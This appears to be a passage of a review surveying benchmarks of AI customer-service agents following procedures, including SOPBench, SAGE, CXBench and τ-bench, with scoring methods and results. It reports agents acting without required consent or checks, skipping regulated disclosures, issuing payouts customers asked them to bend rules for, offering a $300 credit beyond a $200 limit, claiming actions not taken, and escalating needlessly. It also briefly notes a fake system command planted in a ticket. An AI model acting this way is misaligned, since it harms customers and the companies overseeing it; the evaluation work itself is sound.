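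### SOPBench

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same behaviour in cases where the information an agent needs is usually available, but the agent has to look it up before acting. It includes over 900 cases and 167 tools across seven service domains, including banking, healthcare and a motor-vehicle office.

In *AgentOrca*, the first version of the work, Li and colleagues wrote each rule twice, as text for the agent and as code for scoring. Before booking a driving test, for instance, the agent must confirm that the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has picked a valid slot. A generator varies which of these conditions hold, so in many cases the agent should refuse. Rules can also offer alternatives (a password or a social security number) or set an order (first check that the vehicle is registered, then that it is insured).

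To pass, an agent must break no rule, leave the database in the correct final state, and make every required check before acting. Because of the last requirement, an agent that books the test without looking up the customer's age fails even if it guessed correctly and the customer is 40. *ABSTRAL* (2026), which uses the bank cases, lists five criteria that a run must meet, each corresponding to a type of failure: a faulty tool call, a broken rule, a wrong final database, a skipped prerequisite, and a wrong decision about the request itself.

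Of the 18 models tested in Li and colleagues' full version, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best. Other powerful models passed 30% to 50% of cases, and small ones did much worse. The spread was similar in the first version, which had 663 cases in five domains. GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and GPT-4o-mini 44%. Reasoning models did not always do better, though. On the first version's healthcare cases, the reasoning model o1 passed 92% and GPT-4o 74%, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, passed 55%.

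These pass rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o passed 65% of the bank cases in the first version. *ABSTRAL* reports a rerun in which it passed 50% of a sample of 40. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) recalculated GPT-4o's published result on 125 bank cases and got 82%. They had left out nine other cases, some of which no agent could pass because of bugs in the simulated bank. In one, the bank reported that a bill payment by credit card had succeeded but never changed the card's balance.

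### Newer models and a different controller

Yu, Yin and colleagues also ran newer models on SOPBench in July 2026. They rewrote each procedure as step-by-step pseudo-code that specifies which tool verifies which condition. The models worked with the official text, with the whole rewritten procedure, or with a controller that showed only the active part of it. These are the pass rates on the 125 bank cases for two strong recent models and two weaker old ones:

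| Model | Official text | Rewritten, shown in full | Rewritten, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

On the bank cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved almost entirely on requests that it should have refused. It passed 69% of those with the official text, 93% with the rewritten text and all 86 with the controller, while its pass rate on requests that it should have carried out stayed between 72% and 77%. Most of its gain on these cases therefore came from the clearer text. The controller still helped strong models across all seven domains, raising the overall pass rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.2% to 92.9% and that of Qwen3.7-Plus from 85.7% to 91.1%. When Yu, Yin and colleagues instead kept the full procedure visible and put the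 active part at the top, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall pass rate rose to 91.0%, more than half of the gain it made with the controller.

The result for GPT-4o-mini contradicts JourneyBench, where a controller raised the same model's average from 0.437 to 0.649. The JourneyBench controller picks the next node and removes all tools except that node's, while the SOPBench controller leaves every tool available and relies on the model to report when it starts and finishes each part. GPT-4o-mini often kept running checks after it had already done what the customer wanted, which is harder when the tools for those checks have been removed. Reporting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the model's pass rate did not fall significantly when it had to do the same reporting with the full procedure in view. A weak model probably needs a controller that makes decisions for it, and may do worse with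 one that only limits how much of the procedure it sees.

Newer models still make mistakes on procedures taken from real service calls. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) drew 80 procedures from about 350,000 transcripts and tested 17 models on 500 simulated conversations, with tools that could fail. The researchers work for Dialpad, which sells customer-service software. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed a rule-based check in 90.6% of conversations. The check covers whether the agent called the required tools, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation, but it ignores order. Five LLM judges, which also considered whether the agent followed the workflow and whether it claimed actions it hadn't taken, passed 45.0% on average.

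The judges' figures for that model ranged from 34% to 59%, so the exact level is uncertain. On a five-point scale, they gave GPT-5.4 an average of 4.7 for respecting prohibitions and 3.5 for following the workflow, which suggests it seldom did anything forbidden but often missed or muddled steps. Laskar and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which probably lowered the scores. They don't report the conversations with failed tools separately.

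*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents acting on behalf of patients, gives the clearest recent evidence that agents still proceed without the permission or information they need. In 921 of its 1,974 runs, the agent did everything the patient required, but in 254 of those it broke at least one rule. In 164 runs it lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent, and in 126 it acted or sent a message without the evidence to support it, most often because it acted too early. Some runs had both faults. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (82%) and broke a rule in 36% of those.

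## Long and hostile customer conversations

Few of the customers in these tests argued with the agent. *SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) made some of its customers hostile, told all of them to keep the conversation going, and scored turns as late as the fifteenth. It tested 27 models in six kinds of service: shopping refunds, parcel delivery, phone packages, property management, airline refunds and online courses.

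### How SAGE scores a turn

The agent receives the whole SOP as text, plus facts from the company's records. At each turn, it fills in a form with its classification of the customer, the SOP stages it has gone through and the action it chooses, and writes a short message to the customer. It starts again from the first stage every turn, and it names the action without calling a tool.

Three LLM judges classify the customer independently, and the majority decides. A rule engine, which is ordinary code, combines their labels with the company's records and follows the SOP graph to the one correct path and action. The logic score compares the agent's form with this answer:

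logic = 0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action

Classification is the share of the agent's labels that match the judges'. Path is the share of the correct stages that the agent listed, with no penalty for listing extra ones. Action is 1 if the agent chose the correct action and 0 otherwise. The overall score is 80% logic and 20% chat quality, with chat quality being the judges' rating of the message. Shi and colleagues report all of these scores out of 100.

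In the telecom SOP, for example, a customer under contract wants to change package and would owe a penalty. The agent should make the change if the customer is calm and transfer the customer to a person if they are discontented. An agent that mistakes a discontented customer for a calm one and makes the change still gets three of its four labels right. It also gets all five stages of its path right, because the two branches split only at the last stage. The agent has missed an escalation but scores 0.3 + 0.4 + 0, or 70 out of 100.

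Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average logic score, 72.1, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 72.08. Because these scores include partial credit, the share of turns that an agent handled correctly was probably a good deal lower. Partial credit also helps explain why Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, reached 55.2.

### Right classification, wrong action

On average, the models got 72.9% of labels right but chose the correct action on only 41.7% of turns. The gap was widest for shopping refunds, where the figures were 88.0% and 29.5%. Shi and colleagues call this an "execution gap", meaning the models understand the customer's situation but fail to work out what the SOP requires.

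Some of the gap arises because the correct action can depend on several labels at once. If an agent gets each of four labels right 73% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 28% of the time. Such compounding can't easily explain the shopping refunds, though. At 88% accuracy per label, it would take about ten independent labels to bring the share of correct actions down to 29.5%, and the telecom SOP has only four.

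The form may also penalise sensible behaviour. The telecom SOP allows three actions (change the package, say goodbye, or transfer to a person), all of which end the procedure. The agent has to pick one at every turn, even while the customer is still asking questions. If the customer hesitates over a recommended package, the correct action is to say goodbye, and the form has no option for explaining further.

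### Scores by turn

These are the overall scores at four points in the conversation:

| Service | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online courses | 67.0 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| Parcel delivery | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Shopping refunds | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 66.5 |
| Phone packages | 65.9 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| Airline refunds | 61.1 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Property management | 64.1 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 56.9 |

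Shi and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U. They say agents improve until about turn 5 because they learn more about the customer, then get worse as the growing history confuses them. Their main example is property management, where they describe a late fall from about 63 to 57, though the figures in their table are slightly different. The description fits three of the six services well. Scores for shopping refunds peak later and fall only slightly, and those for parcel delivery and online courses rise through turn 15. The average score across the six services falls from 65.1 at turn 5 to 62.8 at turn 15, much less than in property management.

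In several services, deviation becomes more likely late in the conversation, possibly because the late turns are harder. The simulated customers reveal details gradually, raise further concerns and sometimes insist on their position, so the agent has more to weigh at turn 15 than at turn 5. The later scores also exclude conversations that ended early, which leaves the ones that were difficult to settle. In property management, the models had higher logic scores with hostile customers than with cooperative ones, which doesn't fit the explanation that deviation rises because hostile customers stay longer.

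SAGE does not test the same request early in some conversations and late in others, so it cannot separate drift from the effect of later turns being harder. It is also poorly suited to detecting errors that build on each other, because the agent returns to the first stage of the SOP at every turn. An earlier mistake can affect a later turn only through what the agent and customer said about it.

### Customers who change their minds

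*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, autumn 2026) does include a control for length, although most of its tasks involve work such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks that software can grade and spreads each one over a conversation. The simulated user states some requirements wrongly and later corrects them, and adds others that it later withdraws. By the end, the user wants exactly what the original task required, so the original grading still works.

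On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.419 and then 0.384 as the average number of replaced or withdrawn requests rose from 1.6 to 3.4 and then 4.7. The conversations also grew from 13 to 37 turns on average, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the changed requests or the added length lowered the scores.

For the control, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on 125 of the tasks in three ways:

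| How the user gives the task | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Everything in a single message | 0.778 |
| Everything in the first message, then many turns confirming that nothing has changed | 0.734 |
| The same number of turns, with changes of mind | 0.469 |

The extra turns account for only about a seventh of the loss. The rest could come from the changes or from having to piece the request together, because the third condition differs from the control in both respects. The test covered only one model on mostly unrelated tasks, but it suggests that what customers say over 15 turns matters much more than the number of turns, and that harder late turns are the likelier explanation for most of the decline in SAGE.

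Tool calls are the part of IntentFlux closest to customer service. In the control experiment, the tool-call score stayed at 0.952 when the conversation was merely long and fell to 0.667 when the user changed their mind. More changes did not clearly lower the score further, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's tool-call score rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, as the number of superseded requests increased. A common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field. An airline's agent might, for example, enter a customer's new return date as the departure date.

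Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 delivery, in-store and travel tasks in which the agent had to operate software. When the user changed their mind, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, but the share of tasks completed in full stayed at 19%. The partial-credit score recovered when the user restated the final request at the end. A company might get some of the same benefit by having the agent read the full request back and ask the customer to confirm it.

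In a separate comparison, adding a second model call to keep a list of current requests also raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on the 125 tasks, from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfect list, it scored 0.549, still far below its score when the user gave everything in one message. Knowing the current request therefore solves only part of the problem while the old requests remain in the history.

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents for a fictional airline and a fictional software company with 14 types of customer. The agents resolved 66% of tickets from plain, cooperative customers, but less than half that share when customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it on their next turn. Agents often issued a payout or disabled an access key on the opening turn and then failed to undo it, so any confirmation has to come before the agent acts. These conversations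 had at most five customer turns, which shows that agents can go badly wrong even in short conversations. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each ticket had only one type of customer and some tickets were presumably harder than others. All the agents also ran on the same model.

### Hostile customers, and polite ones who insist

Shi and colleagues sorted their simulated customers into three levels. The cooperative ones had simple requests, the middle group had complications such as an unpaid bill, and the hostile ones were angry or had an emergency. Across the three levels, the average logic score fell from 69.2 to 67.0 to 59.8, and the share of replies that the software could not read rose from 1.2% to 3.7%. Chat quality changed little, with scores of 63.1, 63.0 and 61.2.

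The averages conceal large differences between services:

| Service | Logic, cooperative | Logic, hostile | Chat quality, cooperative | Chat quality, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 84.0 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 63.6 |
| Shopping refunds | 74.8 | 58.1 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| Online courses | 78.1 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Phone packages | 67.7 | 55.2 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Property management | 64.4 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 |
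| Airline refunds | 46.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

Customers' requests change along with their tone between these levels. The SOP sends an angry customer with a lost parcel down a different branch from a cheerful one asking when a parcel will arrive. The fall in logic scores therefore combines the effect of hostility with the effect of harder requests. The low score for cooperative airline customers also shows how much the request matters. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models overcomplicated these customers' trivial queries.

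In these results, a good conversation is a poor sign of compliance. In parcel delivery, the logic score fell by almost 30 points while chat quality rose by 8. In property management, the logic score rose while chat quality fell. Chat quality includes a mark for following the SOP, which the judges base on the agent's message. That mark averaged 71.8 out of 100, although the agents chose the correct action on only 41.7% of turns. The phone-package agents had the highest share of correct actions but the lowest mark for compliance. A manager who judged these agents by reading their conversations could easily rank them in the wrong order.

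Results with emotional customers also depend heavily on the model that plays the customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) ran 580 tasks with customers who were, for instance, frustrated, anxious or relieved, and who could leave if dissatisfied. As the agent, GLM-5.3 succeeded in all three attempts on 66.5% of tasks when GLM-5.2 played the customer, and on 31.7% when a Qwen3 model did. That difference is far larger than the effect of hostility in SAGE, so any single figure for how well agents handle difficult customers deserves caution.

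Pressure can also lead to needless escalation. In *XYEval* (2026), simulated customers kept insisting on a misleading suggestion until the agent explained why it wouldn't help, and this lowered performance in most of the domains tested. In one conversation, the customer asked "Are you calling me a liar?" and the agent transferred them to a person unnecessarily, although it had been instructed to expect insistence and defend its reasoning.

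Customers can get agents to break rules without being rude. Some of the airline customers in Devanathan and colleagues' test asked for money they were not entitled to, with requests like "Please skip the usual steps and just issue it". Roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule that forbade it. None of them paid when a ticket contained a fake system command ordering a $500 credit. The model's training seems to have prepared it for obvious attacks but not for ordinary requests to bend a rule. Most of the few agents that refused the customers' requests had a step-by-step checklist from their designers to complete before any payment.

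### Complaints under a $200 limit

Complaint handling gives agents more freedom than a refund procedure, but it still has rules. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents ServiceBench, a benchmark of 2,500 complaint scenarios built from public messages to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery companies. The agent may offer up to $200 of goodwill per case, meaning a voucher or credit given as an apology. Refunds and compensation have separate rules. The instructions tell the agent to ask questions where needed and to offer the lowest reasonable amount.

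Agents tended to offer money before they knew what had happened. Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its opening reply in 92% of cases, after hearing on average about a fifth of the customer's story. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best models, made an offer within two turns in 79% of cases, after hearing about a quarter. An early offer within the limit is not necessarily a deviation, but an agent that knows so little can hardly judge the lowest reasonable amount. Agents handled complaints better when Ng and colleagues gave them the full story at the start. They tended to give in too much to aggressive customers, and they waited for passive ones to lead.

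Agents handled complaints more fairly when they had a written procedure to follow. An LLM judge scored the fairness of the treatment, the process and the outcome from 1 to 5, and GPT-5's average rose from 3.45 to 3.92 with the procedure. The three other models tested gained about 0.4 points each. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agents also received examples of past cases, perhaps because they had trouble reconciling the examples with the procedure.

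In one conversation, an agent exceeded the limit under pressure. A customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that didn't cover her flight. Qwen3-32B offered her a $50 goodwill credit, then $200, then $300 after she threatened to dispute the charge with her bank. When she asked for the full $399, it lowered its offer to $200, and she left to file a complaint with the regulator. Ng and colleagues do not report how often agents went over the limit. Software could easily reject a $300 credit, but by then the agent would have promised it to the customer.

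## Regulated requests completed without a required step

The law prescribes some of the required steps in banking, insurance and healthcare. CXBench, the October 2026 benchmark that includes the bank call about the missing $40, tests whether agents take those steps as well as whether they complete the request. Yu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for each of six fields: banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Seven models attempted each of the 120 tasks once, for a total of 840 runs. GPT-5.4-mini played the customer.

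The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but they both reached it and passed the check on how they reached it in only 13.8% of runs. The 13.8% figure depends heavily on what the check requires.

### From Regulation E to a verdict

Under Regulation E, as published by the CFPB, the notice about written confirmation is due "when the consumer gives the oral notification". The rule covers the bank call because a cash machine paying out the wrong amount counts as an error. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) gives a very similar example, a $100 withdrawal that produces only $20.

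Yu and colleagues turned this duty into a rule card, a short record that connects a requirement to something a grader can look for in the transcript:

| Part of the card | Content for the bank call |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, § 1005.11(b)(2) |
| When it applies | The customer reports the error by phone, and the bank requires written confirmation |
| What the agent must do | Tell the customer about the requirement and give the address |
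| Evidence | Messages in the conversation that convey both |
| Test | The agent conveys both before it asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute |

The bank call fails this test because neither the letter nor the address appears in the transcript. The customer's "yes" to the draft doesn't count as the written confirmation the bank wants, because it only authorises the agent's form.

The test in the last row is stricter than the law. Regulation E ties the notice to the customer's report and does not mention a draft. An agent that gave the notice and the address just after the customer approved the draft would fail the test, even though the customer would have all the necessary information before the call ended. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this checkpoint themselves because a grader can observe it.

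Telling the customer where to send the letter matters as much as telling them it is required. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a bank does not have to give temporary credit if the customer's letter arrives late because it went to the wrong address. An agent that mentions the letter but not the address could therefore leave the customer without the money for the same weeks. The bank must still investigate and correct any error it finds, so a customer with a valid complaint should get the $40 back eventually.

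Yu and colleagues extracted 55 such duties by hand from legal texts and merged the duplicates, which left 53 rule cards. Language models then wrote tasks from the cards, and software rejected any task that referred to a tool, rule or customer detail that didn't exist.

### How the grader works

CXBench splits the process check between ordinary code and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The code checks the order of steps, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted form matches the one the customer confirmed. The judge checks items that depend on meaning, such as whether the agent explained a right. For each item it examines, the judge records a pass or fail, a severity, and the transcript event that supports its decision. One failed item fails the whole run, even if the judge rates it as minor.

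Let o be 1 if the final record is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c and j be 1 if the run passes the code's checks and the judge's checks respectively. Then

process = c × j

success = o × c × j

false-pass = o × (1 − c × j)

Every run with the right outcome is therefore either a success or a false-pass. In CXBench, 582 runs had the right outcome, of which 116 were successes and 466 were false-passes. False-passes were 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome and 55.5% of all runs.

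All-or-nothing scoring can produce low pass rates for agents that do most things right. If a task had ten requirements and an agent met each of them 85% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in about 20% of runs. In CXBench, roughly the same share of the runs that passed on outcome also passed on process. Strict scoring doesn't always produce such low rates, though. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) also requires every check on a task to pass, and the sixteen systems tested passed between 64% and 84% of tasks.

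The scoring also treats very different faults alike. In one insurance task, a customer wanted a total-loss review, in which the insurer decides whether damaged property is worth repairing. The agent, GPT-5.4-mini, read the policy, recorded the required notices, corrected its first draft, got the customer's confirmation and submitted the right review. The code check showed that the agent had never checked whether the caller had authority to report the loss. The judge found that the agent hadn't looked up the existing claim first, and that it had attached the notices to the first draft without properly carrying them over to the corrected one. Skipping the authority check could let a stranger act on somebody else's policy. The notice problem looks more like poor record-keeping, but it would have been enough on its own to fail the run.

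### Results by model and field

| Model | Right outcome | Outcome and process | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.4 passed both checks on 25 tasks and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, passed both on only three, although it did almost as well as GPT-5.4 on outcomes alone. Smaller differences in the table mean little. The 95% interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 15% to 30%, and only six of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seven models include none from Claude, Gemini or the GPT-6 series, so the best current agents might do better.

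The fields differ more than the models. The last column here divides the false-passes by the runs with the right outcome:

| Field | Right outcome | Outcome and process | False-passes among outcome passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 95% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 78% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 65% |
| Telecoms | 67.1% | 26.4% | 61% |
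| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% | 84% |

In banking, the agents nearly always filed the right thing but almost never did so without missing a requirement. In healthcare, they reached the right result in only 19 of 140 runs and met the process requirements in three of those. The other 16 were false passes. At 11.4% of all runs, false passes were rarest in healthcare, but only because so few runs reached the right result. An agent that failed every request would have a false-pass rate of zero, so the rate is useful to a company only alongside the outcome rate.

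Yu and colleagues do not explain why the same models complete 14% of requests in healthcare but at least 67% in each of the other fields. A fault in the healthcare tasks or in the outcome check is about as plausible as unusual difficulty. The headline result does not depend on healthcare, because false-passes still make up 80% of outcome passes when it is excluded.

### How often the judge is wrong

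Of the 466 false-passes, the judge alone rejected 329, the code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Without the judge, the code would have rejected 137 of them, and 53% of all runs would have passed on both outcome and process instead of 13.8%. The headline result therefore depends mostly on one language model's assessment of the transcripts.

To see how reliable that reading was, a senior software engineer reviewed 120 transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini. Yu and colleagues compare the engineer's verdicts with those of the judge in Appendix H:

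| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed the run | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed the run | 10 | 83 |

These counts give an accuracy of 88.3%, which matches the figure in the main text. (Another appendix names GPT-6 Astra as the judge in this comparison, apparently by mistake.)

The judge's errors were mostly lenient. It passed ten runs that the expert failed and failed four that the expert passed, so it passed 33 runs in total, compared with the expert's 27. If the judge made similar errors with the other models, slightly fewer runs followed the process than Yu and colleagues report.

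This is partly because so few runs were good. The judge wrongly failed 15% of the runs the expert passed (4 of 27) and wrongly passed 11% of the runs the expert failed (10 of 93). If these error rates stayed the same, a company using the judge to track an improving agent would start to underestimate the agent once it followed the process in more than about 42% of runs.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to overturn the main finding. False-passes would make up less than half of the outcome passes only if more than 175 of the 329 runs that only the judge rejected were compliant. In the expert's sample, four of the judge's 87 rejections were wrong.

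A systematic error is harder to rule out. Yu and colleagues used those 120 transcripts to refine the judge, so it is probably somewhat less accurate on others. Only one person labeled the transcripts, an engineer on the project rather than a lawyer or compliance officer. The judge's labels mostly match the engineer's, but if a checklist includes an unreasonable requirement, both could apply it faithfully, and their agreement would not reveal the problem.

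Yu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra regrade 720 of the runs, leaving out those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The number that passed on both outcome and process rose only from 100 to 106, but the process verdict changed for 56 runs, so the total is much more reliable than the verdict on any one conversation. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

Other researchers using different graders have found many false passes. *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao and colleagues, reports violations in 27% to 78% of the successes on τ-bench, depending on the model and the type of service. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, contained at least one violation.

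### What the agents knew about their duties

CXBench counts a skipped step as the same failure whether the agent's instructions never mentioned the step or clearly required it. The company can fix the first problem by writing better instructions, but the second requires a better model or an external controller.

According to the appendices, the agent received the customer's opening message, "agent-facing policy instructions" and descriptions of its tools. It did not receive the customer's private facts, and it did not necessarily see the full grading specification. Yu and colleagues don't print the instructions, so the best evidence of their content is an abbreviated task file for the bank call.

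The file lists process requirements in plain English. One is to tell the customer about the written confirmation and the address if the bank requires confirmation. The agents probably received this list, and if so, they knew the general duty. They could also see a tool for recording a Regulation E disclosure about timelines, which suggests that the customer should be told something about the process.

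But the agent also needed to know that this particular bank requires written confirmation, and where to send the letter. The file lists both facts as private, meaning that the simulated customer has them and the agent does not. A customer has no reason to explain a bank's policy to the bank, and a real customer wouldn't know it. Unless a tool returned these facts, the agent could not have known that the duty applied or given the address. A very careful agent might have said that it couldn't tell whether the bank required a letter, but it would still have failed the card.

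The same doubt applies to some of the fixed rules. In the insurance tasks, the agent must read the policy summary before it checks the caller's authority. This order comes from an institution's workflow, not from the regulations Yu and colleagues cite. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 false-passes, by doing the steps in the wrong order or leaving one out. Without this rule, Qwen3.6-Plus would have 24 successes instead of 18. If the instructions didn't specify the order, an agent had little reason to prefer it.

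Missing information can't account for all the failures. The models worked on the same tasks, and GPT-5.4 succeeded on eight times as many as GPT-4o-mini, so a model that used its instructions well must have been able to do much of what the grader required. But in banking and government benefits, about 95% of the runs with the right outcome failed on process. Figures that high across seven quite different models suggest that at least some of the requirements were unstated or impossible to meet. CXBench is therefore good evidence that agents finish regulated requests without required steps, but much weaker evidence about how often they disobey a clear instruction. The task files and run logs in Yu and colleagues' reproducibility package could help to identify which skipped steps broke a clear instruction.

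### Letting the agent submit the form

In the main test, only the surrounding software can submit the form. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with the power to submit forms itself:

| Who submits | Right outcome | Outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| Agent | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| Agent, scored without the checks on submission | 67.5% | 18.3% |

The drop from 20.8% to 0.8%, which comes from a single run, is mostly due to the scoring. One of the fixed rules forbids the agent to submit anything. That makes sense when the software submits the form, but Yu and colleagues kept the rule when they gave that job to the agent, so an agent that submitted the form as intended broke it. Removing this rule raises the number of successes from one to nine out of 120. Removing the other checks on submission as well raises it to 22, compared with 25 when the software submits. The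 remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from 10 points worse to 5 points better.

The 18.3% figure may make the agent look more compliant than it was. The other checks cover whether the customer confirmed before the submission and whether the submitted form matches what the customer confirmed. An agent that failed them may have filed a form without permission, which is a real deviation and what the software is meant to prevent. Yu and colleagues don't say how many of the 13 extra successes involved that. The comparison suggests that controlling the final step made little difference to the agent's other duties, such as disclosures, as one would expect when the controller does nothing to enforce them.

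Yu and colleagues also write that both modes use the same recorded conversations, without rerunning the agent or the customer. This can't be quite right, because the outcome rates differ, and the same final record can't be correct in one mode and wrong in the other. They presumably ran the agent once in each mode. Under the reduced scoring, 35 tasks succeeded in at least one mode but only 12 in both, so one run per task gives little idea of which tasks an agent can do reliably.

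### Why a failed check is not a legal finding

Yu and colleagues say that a false-pass does not establish a breach of the law. They interpreted the regulations themselves. Three senior software engineers reviewed whether the rule cards had turned each duty into a workable check, and people from the industry also reviewed the rules, but no independent lawyer validated them. A failed check may also concern only the institution's own workflow or the benchmark's choice of timing.

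The grader also checks only the conversation and the tool calls. A real bank might show the address on the customer's screen during the call, and a lawyer would have to decide whether that satisfied Regulation E. Passing the checks doesn't establish compliance either, because the test ends once the dispute is on file and much of Regulation E concerns what the bank does next. As Benton explains, the bank must report its findings within three business days of finishing the investigation and correct an error within one business day of establishing it.

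Genesys, which sells customer-service software, and Research Ireland, a public body, jointly funded the work, and one of the authors works at Genesys. *Genesys Puts AI Trust at the Center of Its Agentic CX Strategy*, in the trade publication CX Today, describes a Genesys partnership to develop more reliable agents for businesses. A company with such a product benefits when general-purpose models look unsafe for regulated work. There is no sign that this influenced the results, and the rule cards cite their sources, so readers can check them against the law.

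CXBench has no human baseline, so it is hard to judge how bad 13.8% is. Banks also break these rules when no language model is involved. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that examiners have found banks taking more than ten business days to investigate without giving the temporary credit they owed, or giving it without the interest. Trained staff would presumably do better than the agents on the same 120 tasks, but many of them would probably fail too, because one minor omission on the checklist fails the whole conversation.

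## Airline, retail and telecom policies under repeated trials

CXBench gave each agent one attempt at each task, so its results don't show whether an agent handles a request correctly every time or got lucky once. τ-bench, the shop and airline test with the Mei Davis brief, repeats its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its check of the final database works only if each brief leads to a single correct result, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the ones it rarely or never completed.

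### Pass^k

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks four times each, completing one task every time and each of the other three tasks three times. That is 13 successes in 16 attempts, so pass^1, the ordinary success rate, is 81%. For pass^2, the reliable task counts as 1 and each of the others as C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6, and the average is 62.5%. The agent completed only one of the four tasks every time, so pass^4 is 25%.

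GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, completed 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of completing every task, and 61% if it had always completed the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others.

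Most customers get only one attempt, so the share of customers that an agent fails depends on pass^1. Pass^k is more useful for judging a trial run, because an agent with a high pass^1 and a low pass^4 can handle a request correctly in a demonstration and then get it wrong for the next customer who asks for the same thing.

An agent can fail a task without deviating from the required pathway. Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail runs. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 19%, it completed only part of the request. Only a quarter involved a wrong decision about the rules. In one of these, a customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allows one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first, but the agent exchanged one item straight away, which made the other exchange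 impossible.

### Telecom tasks in which the customer also acts

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves. A customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming for the line, but only the customer can turn off aeroplane mode. The simulated customer therefore has its own tools, which let it read a simulated phone's status bar or restart the phone when the agent asks.

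Each task combines several faults, such as aeroplane mode being on and roaming being off. Software can generate 2,285 such combinations, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A run passes if the phone works at the end, even if the agent skipped the diagnosis and had the customer try one fix after another.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks in a single run. On telecom, o4-mini completed 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Part of the difficulty was working through a customer. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. With a customer, both models' success rates fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

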